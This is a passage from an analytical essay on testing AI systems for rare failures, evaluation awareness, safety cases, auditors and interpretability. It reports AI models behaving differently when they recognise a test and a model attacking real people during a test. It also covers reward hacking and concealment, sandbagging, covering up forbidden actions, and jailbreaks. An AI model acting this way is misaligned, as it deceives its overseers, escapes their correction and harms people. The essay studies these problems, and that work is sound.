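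Suppose a dangerous output requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs once in 10,000 runs. The real samples would contain six or seven of each, enough to estimate each rate roughly. If the two values occur independently, multiplying the rates gives a rough estimate that they coincide once in 100 million runs. If the same inputs tend to cause both, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the true rate could be thousands of times higher.

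Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate. Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ as follows:

$$D(p,q)=\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, while one ten times too high has an error of only 1.4. This asymmetry is sensible for safety work, where an underestimate is usually worse. But many of the raw estimates were zero, and the error formula gives no value for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a second formula, fitted to minimise the error against known probabilities. A tester worried about a real danger would not have those probabilities.

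*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), a follow-up paper, identifies faults in both approaches. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no triggering input, so its estimate is zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events, because the method makes the two parts uncorrelated but not independent. The paper proposes dividing a rare event into stages. If one input in 100 reaches the first level of a danger score, one in 100 of those reaches the second, and so on for four levels, the event happens once in 100 million inputs. A few thousand runs at each stage could be enough to estimate this, if the tester can generate new inputs that reach each level.

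These experiments also rely on inputs drawn from a distribution with a known formula. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, so most of their inputs were nonsense. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of text that millions of customers will type.

#### Forecasting from a sample of requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes a sample of requests and estimates the chance that each one will produce a specified behaviour. This chance can be far too small to observe directly, but a language model assigns a probability to every token, so the chance of a particular harmful answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

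The forecast depends on the largest of these chances, since a few unusual requests may account for most of the risk. The largest chance tends to grow in a regular way as the sample grows. In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests has a $10^{-12}$ chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a $10^{-9}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 12 to 9. If it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 3.8 for the worst of a million, a chance of about one in 6,000.

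Like this example, the published forecasts extend to about a thousand times as many requests as the sample. Over that range, small errors in the trend change the forecast a great deal. If the exponent shrank by a fifth each time instead of a quarter, the worst of a million requests would have a chance of one in 40,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* lists uncertainty estimates and better checks of the fitted trend as further work. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble those in the sample, so an attacker who finds a new kind of request could make the forecast far too low.

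#### Comparing forecasts with real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked a different kind of forecast against what happened after release. They took conversations people had held with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team graded real replies the same way. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

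The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones, and the correlation between the two (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.91. This correlation overstates the accuracy of the predictions, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, and even a crude forecast that got their order right would correlate well. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was most useful when rates changed, and it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

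Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", which an earlier model had used to game its training rewards. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools available to the model. They calculate that no error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had copied the real environment perfectly.

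This is the best evidence in this section that sampling works for language models, but it concerns fairly common misbehaviour. The team aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 3 of 100,000 replies. That takes around 100,000 conversations, and rarer kinds would take proportionally more. The grader is also a learned model, so if it fails to recognise some misbehaviour, both the forecast and the measured rate could be too low.

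### When the model recognises the test

Zero-failure bounds and conformal prediction both require test cases that represent later ones. A test that the model recognises as a test may not meet this condition, even if its wording is realistic. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

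Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real cases but never when it classifies a case as a test. If it correctly classifies 96 per cent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2 per cent of them. Running a million tests would give a very precise estimate of that 0.2 per cent, but the rate in real cases would still be 5 per cent.

The 96 per cent figure does not show that this happened, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. The figure would also be more informative if compared with the rate in ordinary use. If a model suspected a test as often when working for customers, its suspicions would not make the tests unrepresentative.

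Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card's finding that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure depends on tools that read the model's internal state. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse.

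Researchers can answer that question more directly by controlling what the model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single task, but the fall for Fable 5.2 is large.

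OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did have an effect, which was opposite for correct and incorrect descriptions. The models that most often stated a wrong objective also had the largest gaps. For instance, an agent might mistake a warning for an obstacle it should overcome to prove its skill.

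The two findings are compatible. In that sentence, peralice told the model that the test was a benchmark and what it measured, so the model's inference about what the testers wanted may explain both results.

Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model more dangerous. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain the attacks, and the researchers recommend treating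 such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Since the effect can go either way, testers cannot correct for it by multiplying every failure rate by a fixed number. Tests that resemble real work are a better remedy. Williams and colleagues found that their simulated conversations aroused suspicion about as often as real ones did, and far less often than traditional tests. This approach works for situations that customers have already created, but it helps much less with an agent's first chance to steal its own weights or disable a monitor, because testers have to invent the scene.

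### System cards, safety cases and outside evaluators

Companies usually publish a system card with each model they release, describing their tests and the results. Outsiders can use the cards to compare models and criticise the testing methods, as Cheema did. Some cards disclose weaknesses in the tests. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model had significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always put it into words. But the company chooses which tests to run and report, and readers have no independent way to find out what the card omits.

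Companies could make system cards more informative by publishing forecasts in them, as Williams and colleagues suggest. If a company predicted two cases of a given misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, it could report the real rate a few months later. Readers would then learn how far to trust its next card, though they would still depend on the company to measure the real rate honestly.

Some companies also make arguments that resemble the safety cases in the section on process evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through a series of claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. One claim is that severe, hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. Four others support it, and they concern experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how Anthropic trained the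 current models, and the results of alignment tests.

The requirements for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, had numerical limits, while Anthropic's claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely". It is hard to judge how strong four such claims are together, particularly if they share a weakness. If earlier models also hid their behaviour from testers, both the experience with those models and the latest test results would be misleading. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

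Other claims in the report concern containment, which was also the main reason NASA could fly its learning network. Anthropic considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown misalignment that affects the model's behaviour everywhere. Containment is therefore weakest where the tests would also have failed. The F-15's pilot could fall back on a conventional controller that engineers understood, but a company whose agents do much of its work may have no equivalent.

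Google DeepMind has proposed a safety case based on inability. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out facts about its own deployment and get round oversight. A model that fails these tests is very unlikely to be capable of secretly pursuing its own goals in real use. The argument avoids judging the model's intentions, but it assumes that the model tried its best on the tests. It also stops working once models can pass them, and the recent results on test recognition suggest that it will be hard to keep claiming that models lack situational awareness.

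Outside evaluators can check some of what companies write about themselves, if they have enough access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic required no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. However, a reviewer who has only the report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but not whether the tests happened as described.

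Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It has given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

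Unlike readers of a published document, people inside the company may be able to compare a claim with the original logs, find out whether a safeguard was on during a particular period, or learn of a worrying test that the system card left out. They can't supply a failure rate that nobody has measured, and a model may recognise their tests as easily as the company's. Comparing them to bank examiners also overstates their authority, because bank examiners represent a regulator with legal powers, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it is examining.

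The restrictions on publishing affect outsiders most. Readers often can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or removes a detail they need to judge the conclusion. Companies also release models so often that a delayed report may describe one that few customers still use. Evaluators can help by stating what access they had, what the company could veto and what it removed. Jurkovic and colleagues put such a statement at the top of their review.

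## Would understanding the model's insides make these methods unnecessary?

Understanding the model's insides probably wouldn't make these methods unnecessary, although it would make several of them stronger. People disagree about how much explanation a safe system needs. Some think developers of high-stakes systems should use only models that people can understand, while others think a well-tested model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it. Interpretability researchers hope to avoid this choice by working out how trained networks produce their answers.

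### Readable models and reliable ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for readable models. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin reports that a model with three if-then rules, about age and past crimes, predicts equally well.

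The short model needs fewer entries, which leaves less room for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is. Many judges may not know this, but anyone could see such an omission in a list of three rules.

Rudin denies that readable models are generally less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other on the same data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again.

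This argument is strongest when each input has a clear meaning, like age or the number of past arrests. For camera images, Rudin claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The advice doesn't help much with language models, because nobody has a short list of rules that can write software or hold a conversation. A readable model may also stop being readable as it grows. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a review by the AI research institute MIRI, asks whether a system of 100,000 logical rules would be any more transparent than a statistical network of the same size.

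The philosopher Alex John London defended the opposite view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without a settled explanation of why it stabilizes mood. Trials showed that these drugs help, and London argues that careful testing can justify using an opaque model in the same way. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that doctors can have good reason to believe an opaque algorithm's results if the process that produces them is reliable. They count verification and validation, robustness tests, the algorithm's past successes and failures, and expert knowledge as evidence of reliability. They add that doctors must still work out what they ought to do with a reliable result.

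I find the comparison with drugs persuasive for a fixed model with a narrow job, such as reading one kind of scan. It is weaker for the systems in the previous section. Human bodies change little between a drug trial and a prescription, but a company may update its model every few weeks, and customers keep finding new uses for it. Unlike a drug, a model may also detect that it is being tested.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers can now discover a "jailbreak", a trick that gets round a model's safeguards, only by trying it. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Amodei also expects better interpretability to help bring AI into safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could do great harm.

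### How an explanation can shorten a proof

The programs in the section on control theory compute sound bounds from weights that nobody understands, but usually only for a limited region of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether an explanation of the network could shorten a proof about all its inputs.

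The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention layer, which sets how much weight each number in the input gets, and no other layers of neurons. On average, the models gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of inputs.

The model finds the largest number by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. For the input 5, 20, 18, 3, the number 20 therefore gets about 12 times as much attention as 18 and 92 per cent of the total, so the model outputs 20. The hardest inputs have several numbers just below the largest. For 19, 19, 20, 19, the number 20 gets only 53 per cent of the attention.

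A verifier can prove the model's accuracy without any explanation, by running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. That is manageable here, but using ten numbers instead of four would give more than a billion billion inputs.

A shorter proof separates the model's calculation into three parts: where it attends, what it copies, and the last number's direct effect on the answer. Attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them could alone. The verifier can therefore prove that the model is right about 5, 20, 18, 3 by checking simpler inputs, such as 20, 5, 5, 3 and 20, 18, 18, 3, each of which can be reused for many complicated ones.

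Even shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation. The last number hardly affects where the model attends, so the verifier can group many cases together and assume the worst case for each group. It can also replace a large table of attention scores with a simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, and allow for the resulting error.

| Proof | Approximate calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
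|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the three parts and check simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group cases and assume the worst about each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two tables with simple patterns | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the leftover error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof is an excellent trade, since it needs about four million times less calculation and the guarantee falls by less than five percentage points. The later proofs lower the guarantee much more and save less calculation. All five guarantees are true of the same models, so a figure of 61 per cent means only that this proof can't rule out a model getting 39 per cent of inputs wrong.

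The last row shows the result when a verifier can only loosely bound the parts that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call these parts "structureless" because they look like noise. In practice they mostly cancel out, but a verifier that can't show this must assume that they all push towards the wrong answer.

Suppose 1,024 small errors of 0.01 each affect an output. If their signs are random, their sum will typically be about 0.32. If they all have the same sign, it will be 10.24. When a model's right answer leads by 1, random errors will almost never change the result, but a proof has to allow for errors that all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified several matrices separately. Each simplification was accurate, but the combined limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.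 They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was also tighter when the simple pattern matched the model better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations. An explanation that leaves out something important will produce a weak guarantee, even if it sounds convincing.

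### Larger networks

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as working out which single rotation equals two rotations in a row. The paper's new explanation gave shorter proofs and tighter guarantees than earlier ones, and for a substantial fraction of the networks the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy.

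*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a network that does clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. Earlier researchers had explained most of such a network but left one layer of neurons as a black box. The paper explains that layer as a form of numerical integration and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

People wrote these proofs by hand for each task, which would be hopeless for a language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate the work. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to describe the model's internal numbers as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A crosscoder is a network of this kind that covers many layers at once. A general method for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model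 that has a crosscoder.

The proof follows the error from layer to layer. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the largest possible error in the crosscoder's description of layer $l$, $K_l$ the most that the layer can magnify an existing error, and $t_l$ the new error that arises there:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+t_l$$

If each layer can triple the error it receives and adds 0.1, the total error is at most 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and 4 after four. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the resulting guarantee was informative for single layers of neurons but useless for the whole model.

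Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. A change to the crosscoder's training reduced this overlap, raising the strongest feature's average share of the activity at a neuron from 30 to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. This is useful progress, but the model is tiny by current standards. A guarantee for a whole commercial model would need far smaller errors, or a way to show that the errors cancel out.

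### What auditors gain from access

Auditors can use a model's internals long before anyone can prove anything about them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss serious problems. Such auditors cannot try every input, so the results depend on which ones they think of. They also cannot tell whether a harmless answer came from a harmless model or from a filter placed after it. A developer who learns what the tests are can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

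Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. "White-box" access covers the model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and the company's own test results. To limit the risk of theft, a company can let auditors run any analysis they like on its computers but not copy the weights.

Much of this argument depends on access to the model rather than understanding of it. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, as Pei and colleagues did with road images, without knowing what any neuron does. Retraining the model can also bring out a dangerous ability that it does not normally show.

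An exercise that Anthropic reported in March 2025 supports the case for access. Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated grader used in its training, and to conceal this. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because the grader supposedly scored such recipes higher. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and the training data discovered the hidden objective, and the one that could only send messages did not. Some of the successful teams used features of the kind described above, but searching the training data also helped, so the result doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed.

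Later that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well on Anthropic's misbehaviour tests, but it often said that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising tests and suppressed them. Misbehaviour then became more common in some of the tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given in December 2025, presents this work as an influential example of what interpretability can do. Researchers can use the method once they have found one relevant pattern, without understanding the whole model. Changing a network's internal activity can also disrupt other behaviour, so researchers have to compare the effect with that of random changes of similar size.

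Access to internals was less useful in another 2025 exercise on "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and a second team tried to distinguish these from models that were simply weak. The second team could not do this reliably by talking to the models or by taking simple measurements of their internal activity. Retraining on a correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

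Testing a system from the outside keeps one advantage over any analysis of its internals, because it shows how the system actually behaves on the inputs tried, whatever its design (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). The paper treats the access needed for such tests as the minimum for a useful audit and asks when auditors need more. Casper and colleagues hold a compatible position, and also want every audit to state what access the auditors had.

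### When an explanation is plausible and wrong

Many explanations come from a simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that always matched would make the original unnecessary. An explanation can also match the original's answers for the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica imitated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a program that used only those could have produced similar results.

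Maps meant to show which parts of an image a network relies on can mislead in a different way. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two such maps, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A researcher who displayed only the first would appear to have explained why the network recognised the dog.

Features in language models have a similar weakness. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a request about growing a dangerous pathogen. The most active features describe pathogens, so an auditor who read them would block the request. After a small change of wording, the most active features describe workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

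They tested models from five families and compared the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording. The figures below are approximate averages across layers for the most damaging changes they found:

| Model, with the same type of feature network | Features kept after one synonym | Features kept after a full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

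Some of these changes may be correct. A dictionary synonym can alter the meaning of a sentence, and GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the smallest rewordings. To separate the two explanations, Ladner and Althoff used the methods of the control-theory section to compute a sound bound on the difference between a layer of the model and the network that stands in for it. The difference was substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and larger in the later ones. Special training cut the bound by about 90 per cent for one layer, but even then they could prove only two or three of the 20 features robust to rewording.

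This is a good use of formal proof because it shows how far an auditor can trust the explanation. But each proof covers only one layer and only inputs close to a given sentence.

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that such limits will probably remain. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to very reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can say anything but its internal activity is much harder to fake. He now objects that the methods make errors, that researchers have no known right answer to check them against, and that it is extremely hard to prove that a model contains no deception, since a search that finds nothing may have missed it.

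One reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could avoid the last problem by running only that part. Another replied that existing explanations account for roughly 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts they address. Even a nearly complete explanation might consist of many small rules that are each understandable but have unexpected effects when combined.

Nanda does not recommend giving up on interpretability, because outside tests also have serious weaknesses and its mistakes may differ from theirs. The benefit would be small if both were wrong about the same models, much as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs. Nanda is also unsure how far this pessimism applies to a future in which AI systems do the research.

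Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to understand whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the Google DeepMind team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions.

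Lindsey's reasons make interpretability sound more necessary than before, though its aim is narrower. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. Models have also attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its outputs may not reveal this.

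### What a correct explanation leaves undone

Even if researchers had a complete and correct explanation of a model, somebody would still have to decide what the model ought to do. "Give the largest number" is an easy requirement to write, but most useful jobs have no requirement that simple. Anyone can now learn that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, but no analysis of the program will settle whether a court should use such a score, because that is a question about justice.

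An explanation of the model also contains no facts about the world the model operates in. The hand-written braking rule in the first section is completely readable. But a car closing at exactly 15 metres per second, just too slow to trigger the speed condition, starts braking only 20 metres from the obstacle. If it can slow by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle. A reader who doesn't know how well the brakes work can't see the fault, and on ice the shortfall would be much larger. MIRI quotes a 1993 paper by John Fox, which warns that a proof is only as good as the designer's ability to anticipate hazards. Fox adds that real surroundings always contain events nobody can predict.

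Finally, an explanation can identify hard cases without showing how often they occur. In the models that find the largest of four numbers, the copying step becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7. This hardly matters if the inputs are random, because all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 10,000. But if a shop used the model to compare the number of items in four customers' baskets, all four numbers could be that small in most inputs. The explanation would show the shop's engineers where to look and could save them much testing, but they would need a sample of real baskets to estimate the failure rate.
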